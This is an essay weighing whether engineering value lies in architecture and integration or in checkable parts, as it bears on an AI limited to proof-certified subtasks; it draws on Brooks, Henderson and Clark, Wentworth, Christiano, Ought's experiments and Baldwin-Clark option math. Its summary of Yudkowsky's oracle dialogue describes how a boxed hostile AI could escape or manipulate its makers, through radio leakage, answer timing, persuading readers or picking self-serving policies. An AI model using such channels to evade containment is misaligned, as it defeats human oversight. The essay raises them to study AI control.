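# Whether engineering value lies in architecture and integration or in checkable parts

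## What the question asks and where it came from

Modern chips, phone networks and drugs are too complicated for one person to design, so their makers divide the work into parts, give the parts to different teams, then combine the results and test whether the whole works. The economist Langlois (1999) traces the idea of managing complexity in this way to writers on design in the 1960s. Anyone who runs such a project faces the question of how much of the product's value comes from the parts and how much comes from dividing the work and combining the results.

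The question also matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm. One family of proposals deals with an AI that is a far better engineer than any human but might not want what its makers want. The AI would work only on subtasks, and people would use its answer only if a checker, usually a small program that they understand well, accepted it. People would still choose the product, divide it into subtasks, write down exactly what each part must do, and join the parts. The usefulness of such a *certified-subtasks-only AI* depends on how much of the value lies in the work left to people.

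Engineers have already built early versions. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, describes "vericoding", in which a neural network writes a program together with a proof that the program does what it should, so that people can run the program without trusting the network. He reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three programming languages with proof-checking tools, and his team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal. Those figures are from November 2025 and are probably out of date. The network was also given a statement of what each program should do, so the figures don't cover the work of deciding what a messaging app should guarantee.

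### The provability oracle

Doubts about the usefulness of such an AI predate the tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the mathematics of safe AI, expressed them in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an invented conversation between Alice, who wants a harmless AI, and Bob, who keeps finding flaws in her designs. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is the usual set of axioms for mathematics. An oracle is a system that its makers intend to answer questions safely and do nothing else, according to the *Oracle* entry in Arbital, the online encyclopedia that first published the dialogue.

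Alice begins by proposing an oracle, an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Bob objects that this restriction is hard to state formally, and that a mistake in the system's goals could give it aims besides answering. He also argues that a "genie", an AI that carries out tasks in the world, could do far more good if it worked, so an oracle only 0.01% safer would not be worth building instead. An oracle that answers by writing the code for a genie is as useful as a genie, but no easier to build safely.

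Alice responds by putting the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and only a radio link to send down the answers. Bob points out that radio waves leaving the chamber depend on the currents in the computer's transistors, and that people cannot list every trick open to something much smarter than they are. She adds three layers of simulation and keeps the AI ignorant of its own hardware. Bob replies that it can still manipulate whoever reads the answers, and that if she hides the existence of humans, it may work out a good deal from its own code. So she cuts the answer down to a few bits. When he says the timing of the answer could also carry information, she fixes the timing. By now the best use she can find for the machine is to ask which of two policies would do more to get the world out of its trouble with AI. Bob says nobody could trust the reply, because a hostile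 system would pick whichever policy suited it.

Her last design requires no trust. People choose a theorem in advance, the AI writes a proof of it in ZF, and a verifier reads the proof and outputs a single bit, 1 or 0. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless.

Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the prime numbers. Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the box could take mathematics further than humans would get in two hundred years. He agrees that certain fields would be decades ahead, but says his own would be ahead by only a week or a month. He says researchers at MIRI almost never knew exactly which theorem they wanted, and never for more than about seven days at a time: "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them."

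Bob is talking only about one research group, whose concepts were still unformed, and he asks whether the box could rescue the world, which is a much harder test than whether it would be worth its cost. Yudkowsky gives no count behind the week or the month, and he never finished the dialogue, whose second half is still marked "work in progress". Bob estimates that the same machine would gain some fields decades and his own field days, and the difference is how far ahead each field knows its questions. He doesn't place engineering on that scale. Engineers can state exactly what a circuit for multiplying two numbers must do, but nobody can state as exactly what will make people want to buy a phone.

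Engineers also need more than one bit, because knowing that some circuit meets the requirements doesn't give them the circuit. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* noted that the box is equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions. People could ask it whether a solution exists that starts with 1, then whether one exists that starts with 0, and continue like this until they had the whole solution. Paul Christiano had described the same method in 2010, in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, as part of a scheme for getting honest answers out of a hostile AI by threats and rewards. He later added a note that the scheme does not work, after readers objected that several such AIs might coordinate to withhold answers. That objection concerns the AI's motives,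 not the search method, so a box that emits single bits could in principle deliver a design if the AI were cooperative or well controlled.

Alice also asks whether the AI could suggest which theorems to prove. Bob refuses because an AI that picks its own theorems has a rich output channel and many ways to influence what people build next, and he fears that it would smuggle in something deadly. Similarly, letting an AI choose a chip's architecture would make the AI more useful but bring back the risk that the checker was there to remove. Yudkowsky ends by advising readers to spell out in concrete detail how they would use a restricted AI, because he expects that most plans will then turn out either unsafe or of little use.

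Part of what Bob could only imagine has since happened. The mathematician Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes that language models have begun to refute old conjectures and to solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars of computing. He still comes close to Bob's position. He holds that theorems and proofs were always by-products of mathematical work, and that its product is human understanding. That may be right about mathematics, but applying it to engineering takes further argument, because someone who buys a chip is paying for one that works and may care very little whether anyone understood anything in making it.

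### Terms

A *certificate* is evidence that lets someone confirm an answer without trusting whoever produced it. For example, a completed sudoku grid certifies that the puzzle has a solution, because anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes in a minute, no matter who filled it in. A formal proof is the strictest kind of certificate. Many people assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A comment in the discussion of John Wentworth's *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* says this intuition comes from thinking about the special class of problems that have certificates.

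A *specification* states exactly what a part must do, and a checker tests the part against it. A joiner's order for a door, for example, gives its height, its width and the side for the hinges. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how the work is divided between person and checker. The theorem's statement is short, but its proof takes hundreds of pages. If someone writes both in Lean, a program checks the proof, and a person has to confirm only that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. Similarly, a door can match its order exactly and still open onto the stairs because the order put the hinges on the wrong side.

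*Architecture* is the choice of what the parts are, what each one does, and how they connect, like the floor plan of a house. An *interface* is the set of rules for how one part works with another. At a wall socket, for example, the power company and a kettle maker need to agree on the shape of the plug, the voltage, and very little else. The kettle is a *module*, a part that its makers can design and change on their own as long as it keeps to its interfaces. They can use a new heating element without consulting the power company.

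Langlois writes that the makers of a complex system avoid a "spaghetti tangle" of connections when its pieces communicate only through standard interfaces. In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006), Baldwin and Clark give three purposes for splitting up a design: to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to leave room for an unpredictable future. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, they separate hidden modules, whose designers can make decisions without affecting any other module, from visible ones, which contain the "design rules" that everyone else must obey. An AI limited to certified subtasks fits most naturally into the hidden modules, so someone else has to write the design rules.

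*Integration* means putting the parts together and making the whole work in its real setting. For example, a family in a new house turns on the oven, the heater and the kettle together, and the lights go out. Each appliance works and each plug fits its socket, but nobody added up the load on the circuit. Faults like this cannot be found by checking each part separately.

The *uncertified remainder* is the work on a project that no available checker can confirm. It shrinks when someone invents a better checker or finds a way to specify what people used to judge by eye.

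### Three meanings of "where the value lies"

People who argue over where a project's value lies can mean any of three things, and they often switch between them. They can mean which work takes most of the hours and money, how much the result improves when someone does a particular kind of work better or does more of it, or who ends up with the profit.

An invented bakery shows how much these measures of value can differ. The baker spends €100,000 to open, €2,000 of it on finding a street and €98,000 on ovens and fittings. The shop earns €60,000 a year before rent on the better of two streets and would earn €20,000 on the other. Better ovens would have added €3,000 a year. Measured by cost, nearly all the value is in the ovens and fittings. Measured by the difference it makes, the choice of street is worth €40,000 a year, more than ten times as much as better ovens. But the landlord on the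 better street knows its value and charges €35,000 a year more than the landlord on the other, so most of that gain goes to someone who neither chose the street nor bought the ovens.

For a certified-subtasks-only AI, the second meaning is the one that ultimately matters. It is how much better, cheaper or faster a whole project becomes when one kind of work in it becomes very cheap and very good. Cost is easier to measure, and researchers often use it as a stand-in, but this is fair only if the amount and quality of the work would stay the same after the price fell. Profit is an even weaker guide, since a firm can earn it by owning something scarce, as the landlord does.

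### An invented chip project

In a made-up example, designing a chip takes a company 100 engineer-years, where an engineer-year is the work of one engineer for one year. The blocks in the table are sections of the chip that each have their own job, such as the circuit that multiplies numbers or the one that exchanges data with memory.

| Job | Engineer-years | Could a checker confirm the result? |
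|---|---|---|
| Choosing the product and its architecture | 15 | No |
| Writing the specifications | 10 | No |
| Designing the blocks | 30 | Yes |
| Checking the blocks | 25 | Yes |
| Integrating and testing the whole chip | 20 | No |

A checker could confirm the work done in 55 of the 100 engineer-years, all of it on blocks. An AI could deliver each block with a proof that it meets its specification, and a program could then do the checking that takes 25 engineer-years in the example. The other 45 engineer-years are the uncertified remainder. There is no exact standard for testing the choice of product, and checking a block against its specification does not show whether the specification was right. The example separates checkable work from the rest more cleanly than any real project would. In practice, for instance, a program could confirm that two blocks keep to the interface between them,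 which is part of integration.

Measured by cost, a little more than half of the value lies in checkable parts. The figures don't show how a better architecture would affect sales, or whether the chip's designer or a supplier of blocks would keep the profit.

Wentworth and others who doubt the usefulness of an AI limited to certified subtasks hold that most of the value lies in choosing the architecture and making the whole work. An opposing view, which draws on Baldwin and Clark, holds that good interfaces put most of the value into the parts, where many people or machines can try out improvements separately and a checker can pick out those that meet the specification. Some economists would reject the division itself, because the value of either kind of work depends on how much of the other accompanies it and how easily one can substitute for the other.

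## The view that the value lies in architecture and integration

Frederick Brooks ran the project that produced OS/360, IBM's operating system for its 1960s mainframes, which arrived late and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he asked why two people in a garage could apparently write programs so much faster than a large team. He answered that the garage programmers only need a program that works on their own machine, while the team has to make each program work as part of a system. Its inputs and outputs must fit exact interfaces, it must stay within a budget of memory and computing time, and it must be tested with the other parts in every combination that users are likely to need. Brooks estimated that this makes a program cost at least three times as much to produce. Documenting it and making it general enough for strangers to use triples the cost again,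 for a total of nine times the original.

Brooks based these rules of thumb on his own experience and gave no data for them. The tripling also includes some work that a checker could do. A program can confirm that a part keeps to its interface, and often that it stays within its memory budget. Combinations of parts are much harder to check, because their number grows far faster than the number of parts, and the subtle bugs that worried Brooks came from parts that each worked well alone. He didn't say how much of the extra cost came from these bugs.

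In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Brooks divided software work into its "essence", working out what the program should be, and its "accidents", which include putting the idea into a programming language. He argued that removing all the accidents could not make programmers ten times as productive unless the accidents took more than nine-tenths of all effort. By the same arithmetic, free and perfect blocks would cut the invented chip project only from 100 engineer-years to 45, a little more than a twofold gain.

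Brooks also considered program verification, which is how an AI would certify code. He granted that proofs might reduce testing, but he thought the hardest part of the job was arriving at a complete and consistent specification, so that much of programming is "the debugging of the specification". Bob says nearly the same about theorems in Yudkowsky's dialogue. But Brooks was writing about commercial software, and his clients couldn't say exactly what they wanted until they had tried some version of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. This partly supports the opposing view, because an AI that can easily write certified code can also easily make prototypes, and a client who can try ten versions in a week will find the mistakes in a specification sooner than one who waits a year for the first.

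### Firms that knew the parts

Brooks argued mostly from his own trade. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied why established manufacturers sometimes lose to newcomers over changes that seem minor. They distinguish knowledge of components, such as how a fan's motor works, from knowledge of how the components affect each other. Their example is a maker of large ceiling fans when portable fans come in. The portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls, but its motor sits in the room next to the blade, and the whole fan has to be small and light. The designers therefore have to work out again how motor size, blade size, airflow and housing weight depend on one another.

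Xerox and RCA both got into trouble this way. Xerox had invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers, but when competitors brought out smaller and more reliable machines in the mid-1970s, it took almost eight years to respond and lost half its market share. RCA's engineers built a prototype of a portable transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with such a radio, using technology licensed from RCA.

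The paper's main study is of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned plate, the mask. In early machines the mask touched the wafer, which damaged both. A later kind, the proximity aligner, kept a tiny gap between them. Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of contact machines, offered the gap as an added feature in 1973, but its customers rarely used it. The mechanism that set the gap had previously only held mask and wafer apart while the operator lined them up, but now it had to keep the distance accurate during exposure, and much else in the machine depended on it. Kasper's engineers blamed customers' complaints on the customers' own processing errors. They examined a rival machine from Canon and judged it a copy of their own. Canon took over the market, and Kasper left the industry in 1981. Henderson and Clark found that when one kind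 of machine replaced another, the established firm usually invested heavily in the new kind but sold little of it.

If Kasper had owned a certified-subtasks-only AI, its engineers could have given it the old requirements for the gap mechanism and received a part proven to meet them, and the machine would still have failed. But once somebody had noticed the problem, the missing requirement was probably short, and a checker could have enforced it from then on. The Kasper case therefore supports the view about value much better than any view about cost, because a small piece of architectural knowledge that was easy to write down decided whether years of work on parts were worth anything.

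The same paper contains the best reply to its own examples. Industries go through a period of experiment. Early cars, for example, ran on petrol, electricity or steam and had either steering wheels or tillers. Then a *dominant design* emerges, an arrangement that everybody accepts and engineers stop reconsidering. From then on, Henderson and Clark write, new knowledge about components is worth more to a firm than new knowledge about architecture, because firms compete by refining the parts. Architecture decides which firms survive when it changes, but those changes can be decades apart. Clark later developed much of the opposite case with Baldwin, and *From Manufacturing to Design* (Lenfle and Baldwin, 2007) presents both lines of work as one explanation of how designs shape industries.

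Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, use the control systems of aircraft engines to argue that firms need to understand the parts they buy, because architecture can't be settled once and left alone. Engine makers buy in much of the control system but keep more knowledge than their own production requires. Brusoni and colleagues give two reasons. The technologies in an engine develop at different speeds, so a part that advances quickly stops matching the parts around it, and parts also affect each other in ways that nobody predicted. A firm that understands the bought-in parts can coordinate its suppliers when either problem arises.

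Prencipe (2000), also writing about engine controls, goes further and argues that engine makers need a deep understanding of how components work internally in order to specify, assess, test and integrate them. This is a problem for a scheme in which people write the specifications and an AI does everything below that level, because the people might gradually lose the knowledge that good specifications depend on. Engine makers do buy the parts successfully, but they need staff who understand components the firm doesn't make. Aircraft engines are also a demanding case, with many tightly packed technologies and little room for failure. A maker of office furniture would presumably need much less of this knowledge.

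### Wentworth on interfaces

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI safety, applies the argument to the economy as a whole. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* he uses "interface" for anything that translates between the way a system works and what people want from it, which is broader than the rules connecting two modules. His first example is a refrigerator described by the design writer Don Norman, which had one control marked "freezer" and one marked "refrigerator". One control set the only thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each changed both temperatures, although the labels suggested that each controlled only its own compartment. The owner couldn't get the temperature right even though the parts worked as their maker intended.

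Wentworth argues that good labels are not enough in law or computing, because translating what a client wants into the system's terms takes years of study. Tax accountants, contract lawyers, lobbyists and programmers make a living from this translation, and their high pay shows that it is scarce. He contrasts their work with petrol. A buyer can specify petrol completely by type, volume, place and time, which lets many sellers compete on price, but a buyer of expert work often can't tell a good job from a sloppy one.

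Pay is weak evidence of how much value translation adds. Lawyers, for example, earn well partly because the law restricts who can practise. The essay's better evidence is a dispute Wentworth overheard between a designer and an engineer about a small change to a web page. The designer wanted one element moved to the top and everything else left where it was, and the engineer kept answering that this would push everything else down. They argued for half an hour before it came out that the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down. Both were competent, and each thought the instruction was clear. A checker would have passed whichever version matched the reading written into the specification.

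Wentworth thinks coordination is similarly scarce, even where people want the same thing. He says the startups he worked in had plenty of coordination problems, though they had only about twenty people, who mostly weren't competing for credit. One critic objected that economists trace most of the inefficiency of organisations to conflicting interests, so a group of AI copies with a single aim might escape it. Wentworth answered that prices also carry information, which people need even when they agree about goals. A member of a shared household supported him with an example from the early pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, yet spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk, until they agreed to charge each person in proportion to the risk he or she took and let everyone decide alone. The example supports both sides, since it shows that coordination takes a lot of work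 even among people who trust each other, and that one well-chosen rule can remove most of that work.

### Whether checking is easier than making

Much of the disagreement between Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, is about how easily people can tell good work from bad. In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, Wentworth claims that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it worse than it should be, in ways he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Makers don't fix such faults, he argues, because buyers don't see them. But a commenter reported that looking into popular products had mostly shown him clever ideas he hadn't appreciated. Wentworth concedes that his claim, though testable, would take a lot of resources to test, and neither he nor the commenter gives a count.

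He also makes a more formal argument against the common belief that checking is easier than producing. His counterexample is halting, the property that a program eventually stops. Writing some program that halts is trivial, but Turing proved that determining whether any given program halts is impossible in general.

Christiano answered that someone who delegates work doesn't have to judge every borderline case. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches would need very fine instruments to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one whose halting depends on a deep question in mathematics, he can ask for another. Wentworth objected that this works badly against an adversary, who will search for cases that look clear but aren't. He said reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only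 because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake.

Christiano held that delegation rarely needs perfect checking. An auditor with a reasonable chance of catching fraud deters it. It may be very hard to show that a program has no security hole, but others can usually confirm one that somebody claims to have found, by carrying out the attack if necessary. People could therefore have AI systems find faults in each other's work. He asked for an example of a security hole that remained hard to confirm after someone had pointed it out. He said that the winning entries he had examined from a contest in writing malicious code that looks innocent were fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once explained. Wentworth replied that he wouldn't expect to notice such an example if it existed, and pointed to juries, which often fail to judge between two lawyers' arguments. Christiano did not continue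 the exchange. Another reader added that confirming faults one at a time never shows that none remain.

The halting example is a weak objection to an AI that does only certified subtasks. Such an AI may fail to deliver some correct programs because it can't prove them correct, but it can't deliver an incorrect one unless the checker or the specification is faulty. Wentworth's stronger examples are about the specification. When he shops for a refrigerator, he wants the one that best serves his long-term values. If an AI gave him a proof that a particular refrigerator did that, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values. A commenter observed that this isn't a hard problem in the mathematician's sense, because nobody has managed to state it as a problem.

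Wentworth's best-known case concerns a company whose 100 workers build one expensive product that works only if all their parts do. He makes the backup yellow connector. The product launches and fails, and he can't tell whether his connector was to blame, because finding the faulty part would be a large project of its own. Certificates proving that each part met its specification would help, because investigators would then only need to check whether the specifications were right and fitted together. That might still be a long search, and the product would still have failed. Wentworth also stipulates that the company can't test the whole product repeatedly, which is true of a spacecraft but false of most software.

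Wentworth also imagines outsourcing part of an app and receiving a large chunk of C code. To verify it, he would have to write down what he wanted in a formal language, which he says is as much work as writing the code, or more. If that held everywhere, checkable parts would save almost no work. He gives no measurements, and the ratio of specification work to coding work surely varies. The requirement that a program sort a list takes a couple of lines however clever the program is, while a description of a good user interface may run longer than the code. Researchers have since measured how much work specifications take, which bears on whether the rest of a project can become checkable.

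Several replies to Wentworth argue, in effect, that people can arrange their work around what they can check. A good code reviewer who can't follow a submission asks for a simpler one. A customer with an hour to spend needs only an appliance that improves his life, even if a month of research would have found a better one. These are fair points about ordinary delegation, but they apply less to architecture, where nobody can replace the question of which product to build with one that is easier to check.

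### One indivisible problem

Wentworth makes his strongest claim about research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Christiano had described an idealised scheme in which a person answers a hard question by passing subquestions to assistants, who pass smaller ones to assistants of their own, until each question is tiny. Wentworth objects that alignment has a great many subproblems, and the scheme fails if even one of them cannot be divided without losing a crucial consideration. He accepts that some problems divide well, so examples of such problems do not answer his objection. He expects division to work better for mathematics than for anything that touches the physical world, and he says it already works in production lines and in competitive markets with interchangeable products.

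Division can be useful in engineering without solving every subproblem. A chip company can give an indivisible subproblem to its best engineer and divide the rest, whereas a plan that relies on division alone has nobody to give it to. The company's saving shrinks in proportion to what it can't divide, but it doesn't vanish. Some engineering projects do resemble alignment in that the indivisible part is also too hard for the people available. If no human can work out an architecture for a profitable fusion plant, cheap certified components won't produce one. But Wentworth's argument about alignment gives no reason to think that most projects are like that, and his examples of production lines suggest that many aren't.

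### Ought's experiments

Ought, a non-profit that hoped to use machine learning on open-ended questions, tested whether people can solve problems when each sees only a piece, an idea it called *factored cognition*. In one early series (Ought 2018), programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed the work to a stranger. About a hundred people spent some 47 hours making 281 attempts on 40 problems, and solved four. One chain of 41 players failed with a single wrong line of code still in the program, probably because ten minutes was too short to find it.

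The puzzles would have taken one of these players between 20 and 90 minutes alone. But some players couldn't have solved them at all, and most of the work was spread thinly, so the failures don't show how much harm came from dividing the work. One participant recalled that he made most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. He could do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. At other times he opened a ten-page document and spent his whole turn reading it. Somebody had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that it needed a prime test, and Brooks and Wentworth think this is the work that is scarce.

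In a parallel series, 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar places met online for about an hour a week to answer reading questions from the SAT, the US college entrance exam. Software gave each participant a subquestion, usually with a 90-second limit. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought believed the groups could have answered many or all of the questions with more time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Taking at least six times as long is a major drawback with human workers, but it matters less if the workers are cheap AI systems and people don't have to divide up the questions.

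Partly because the trees of subquestions grew so large, Ought changed its approach in 2019 and divided up the work of checking answers instead of the work of finding them. *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who wants to know what a critic thought of a music album but may read only 650 characters. Two experts have read the whole review. One is honest, and the other tries to get a plausible wrong answer accepted. The judge can ask them up to six questions, and a different judge, under the same limits, then decides which expert answered each question honestly. The only guarantee is that nobody can misquote the review. These trees also became unmanageable. One ran for more than two months, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, without reaching an answer, and Ought wrote that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably.

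The most careful experiment, by Ought (2020), used reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and an argument for that claim. Another expert supplied quotations against the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true.

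| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations for and against it | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| An argument in two layers, one step per judge | 42% | 91% | 69% |

Calling every claim false would have been right 51% of the time, so 69% is a modest success. Ought also chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and separately for each row. Under other rules, the accuracy of the two-layer arguments fell to 59% or 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the results don't show whether two layers work better than one.

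The mistakes are more informative than the averages. Under one of the rules, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", were accurate and seemed to fit. But the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. The clues to this were too scattered through the review to fit into a short quotation, so only someone who had read the whole review could see the error.

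These experiments bear much more closely on Wentworth's claim about alignment than on engineering. A film review has no formal specification, and the judges were people guessing at probabilities, whereas a proof checker gives the same verdict on a step every time. The volunteers also had no architect to define the pieces and their interfaces beforehand, which any chip company would require as a minimum. Ought hoped to move on to arguments five layers deep, but its later posts are about forecasting and Elicit, an AI assistant for finding and summarising academic papers.

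## The view that good interfaces put most value into checkable parts

Ought's volunteers had nobody to decide where one piece of a problem should end and the next begin. People who think most of the value lies in the parts agree that somebody has to decide this. But they think a project needs to do it only once, or once in a long while, and that many people can then improve the parts without consulting each other.

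The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained the advantage of separate parts in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers whose watches each have a thousand parts. Tempus adds one part at a time, and if he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable pieces of about ten parts, joins ten of them into a larger piece, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the piece he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus finishes about one watch in every 23,000 attempts, while Hora finishes about nine in ten of the pieces he starts.

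Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the elements within each subsystem interact strongly and the subsystems interact only weakly. He argued that such systems evolve faster. A module that has been proved correct resembles one of the subassemblies made by Hora, the watchmaker in Simon's parable, because nobody has to redo it when work on another module fails.

The story doesn't explain how to find the boundaries, which are much less obvious in a program than in a watch. The computer scientist David Parnas took up this problem in 1972, using a small program that makes an index of titles. The program makes a copy of each title for every word in it, with that word first, then sorts the copies, so that a reader can find a history of salt under either "history" or "salt". The natural way to divide the program is by its steps, with one module each for reading, copying, sorting and printing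 the titles, but this makes every module depend on how the computer stores the titles. A programmer who changes the storage then has to change nearly everything.

Parnas recommended giving each module one design decision to hide. In his design, the storage module supplies any requested character of any title, and no other module depends on how it does so. A programmer can then change the storage without changing the other modules. An AI could rewrite that module repeatedly, and a checker could test each version against a short description of what storage has to do. But Parnas first had to guess which decisions people would later want to change, and no checker could have confirmed his guess when he made it.

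### System/360

The most famous case is IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. IBM's earlier lines could not run each other's programs, so customers who outgrew one machine had to rewrite their software. IBM decided that all the processors in the new family would run the same programs, and it standardised the connections between processors and devices such as disk drives and printers. These design rules were explicit enough for people outside IBM to build compatible devices. An untrusted AI would also be an outsider, so it would need rules at least as explicit.

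The cost of the rules is hard to separate from the cost of the whole programme. Most of the $5 billion usually quoted went on factories and on machines that IBM rented out. The programme also included the late and expensive operating system that Brooks managed. It was meant to run on the whole family, so compatibility accounted for some of its cost.

IBM also lost control of the connections, as other companies began to sell disk drives and other devices that plugged into its machines. Baldwin (2023) explains that the connections were too simple to patent, so IBM could only sue after the fact. It won most of the cases, but by then the other firms were well established and customers expected open connections.

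According to Baldwin, 12 new subindustries appeared in the computer business between 1965 and 1975. More than 200 firms had entered by 1980, and 80% of them made modules, not whole systems. This is good evidence that well-defined interfaces let outsiders work on parts, but weaker evidence that the interfaces caused the industry to change. Baldwin accepts the criticism that she and Clark inferred a cause from the order of events in a "sample of one". She and Lyra Colfer later reviewed 142 cases and found that organisational boundaries matched module boundaries in about two-thirds of them.

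The case that first interested Baldwin and Clark is harder to classify. Sun Microsystems, founded in 1982, built very fast workstations from off-the-shelf parts and largely drove its rival Apollo out of the market. Apollo also outsourced important components, but Baldwin says Sun won because its design was "more modular". Modularity therefore mattered a great deal, but because anyone could buy the same parts, Sun's advantage lay in how it arranged them.

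### The value of a module

Baldwin and Clark listed an unpredictable future among the reasons for dividing a design, and in their book *Design Rules* (2000) they estimated the value of dividing a design when the future is unpredictable. They used the idea of an option from finance, which is a right to buy something without an obligation to do so. The holder gains if the price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls. Similarly, a designer who tries a new version of a module can use it if it is better and keep the old one if it is worse.

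The model measures each new design by how much better or worse it is than the existing one, which therefore scores zero. It assumes that the value of an attempt follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero, so a single attempt is as likely to be worse as better. The expected gain from redesigning one module is

V = σ√n × Q(k) − C × k − Z

where

- n is the size of the module as a share of the whole design, so an undivided design has n = 1;
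- σ (sigma) is the module's *technical potential*, the standard deviation of the value of one attempt, scaled up to a design of size 1;
- k is the number of independent attempts;
- Q(k) is the average value of the best of k attempts, measured in standard deviations, if designers keep the old version whenever every attempt is worse;
- C is the cost of one attempt, including the cost of testing it;
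- Z is the cost of the changes that a new version forces on other modules, which Baldwin and Clark call the module's *visibility*.

Designers choose the k that makes V largest, and leave the module alone if V is still negative. The value of the whole system is

V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₘ − A

where m is the number of modules and A is the cost of creating the architecture, including its design rules. According to *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, a positive total justifies the investment.

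Q(k) is 0.40 for one attempt, 0.68 for two, 1.17 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Early attempts therefore add more than later ones, and going from ten attempts to a thousand only about doubles the gain.

Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, illustrate Z with a personal computer. An owner can usually replace the graphics card without changing anything else, but a new processor often needs a new motherboard. Gamba and Fusari add that A usually rises with the number of modules, because more modules need more rules, and that paying for the split makes no sense unless somebody improves at least one module.

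### Why splitting helps

Before costs, an undivided design is worth σQ(k). Suppose designers split it into m equal modules whose values are independent and add up to the value of the whole. Variances of independent quantities add, so each module has 1/m of the variance and a standard deviation of σ/√m. The best of k attempts at one module is then worth σQ(k)/√m. There are m modules, so together they are worth

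m × σQ(k)/√m = √m × σQ(k)

Splitting has multiplied the value by √m, so four modules double it and 25 multiply it by five. The total uncertainty is the same, but designers no longer have to take the bad parts of an attempt along with the good ones. If one attempt at a phone has a good camera and a poor battery, and another has the reverse, they can combine the good camera with the good battery.

The extra attempts can also be cheap. If the cost of an attempt is proportional to a module's size, five attempts at each of four modules cost as much as five attempts at the whole. These attempts allow 625 combinations, but designers need to test only the 20 module versions, because the modules' values add up and the best combination is therefore the best version of each module.

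In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark calculated that a modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as a comparable undivided one. Their formula gives about that ratio when a company makes 25 attempts at each of 25 modules instead of one attempt at an undivided design. Splitting the design accounts for only a factor of five. The rest comes from making more attempts, which would also help the undivided design if the company could afford them.

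The result requires the modules to succeed or fail independently. If they always succeeded or failed together, each would have a standard deviation of σ/m, and the m modules would be worth no more than the undivided design.

### An example with costs

In an invented example, σ is €100 million, an attempt at the whole design costs €24 million, and an attempt at one of four equal modules costs €6 million. Before costs, one attempt at the whole is worth €40 million and one attempt at each module is worth €80 million in total, the expected doubling. The table shows the results after all costs when designers choose the best number of attempts. In the second column, only one module affects the others, and replacing it requires €10 million of changes elsewhere. In the third, replacing any module requires €25 million of changes elsewhere.

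| € million | Undivided design | Four modules, few links | Four modules, many links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of attempts | 2 | 5 per module | 5 per module |
| Expected value of the best attempts | 68 | 234 | 234 |
| Cost of the attempts | −48 | −120 | −120 |
| Changes forced on other modules | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| Creating the architecture | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Net value | 20 | 64 | −26 |

The modular design is worth about three times as much as the undivided one when there are few links. With many links, the company loses money by splitting the design and would have done better to leave it whole. Even with few links, modularity can be the worse choice if creating the architecture costs more than about €84 million.

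Once the architecture exists, most of the remaining work is attempts at modules, and a certified-subtasks-only AI could make many more of them. If it cut the cost of an attempt, including testing, to a hundredth, and the company ordered 100 attempts at each module, the net value with few links would rise from €64 million to about €428 million, although people would do no more architectural work than before. This is the strongest argument that such an AI would be useful, and it doesn't require the parts to account for most of the original cost.

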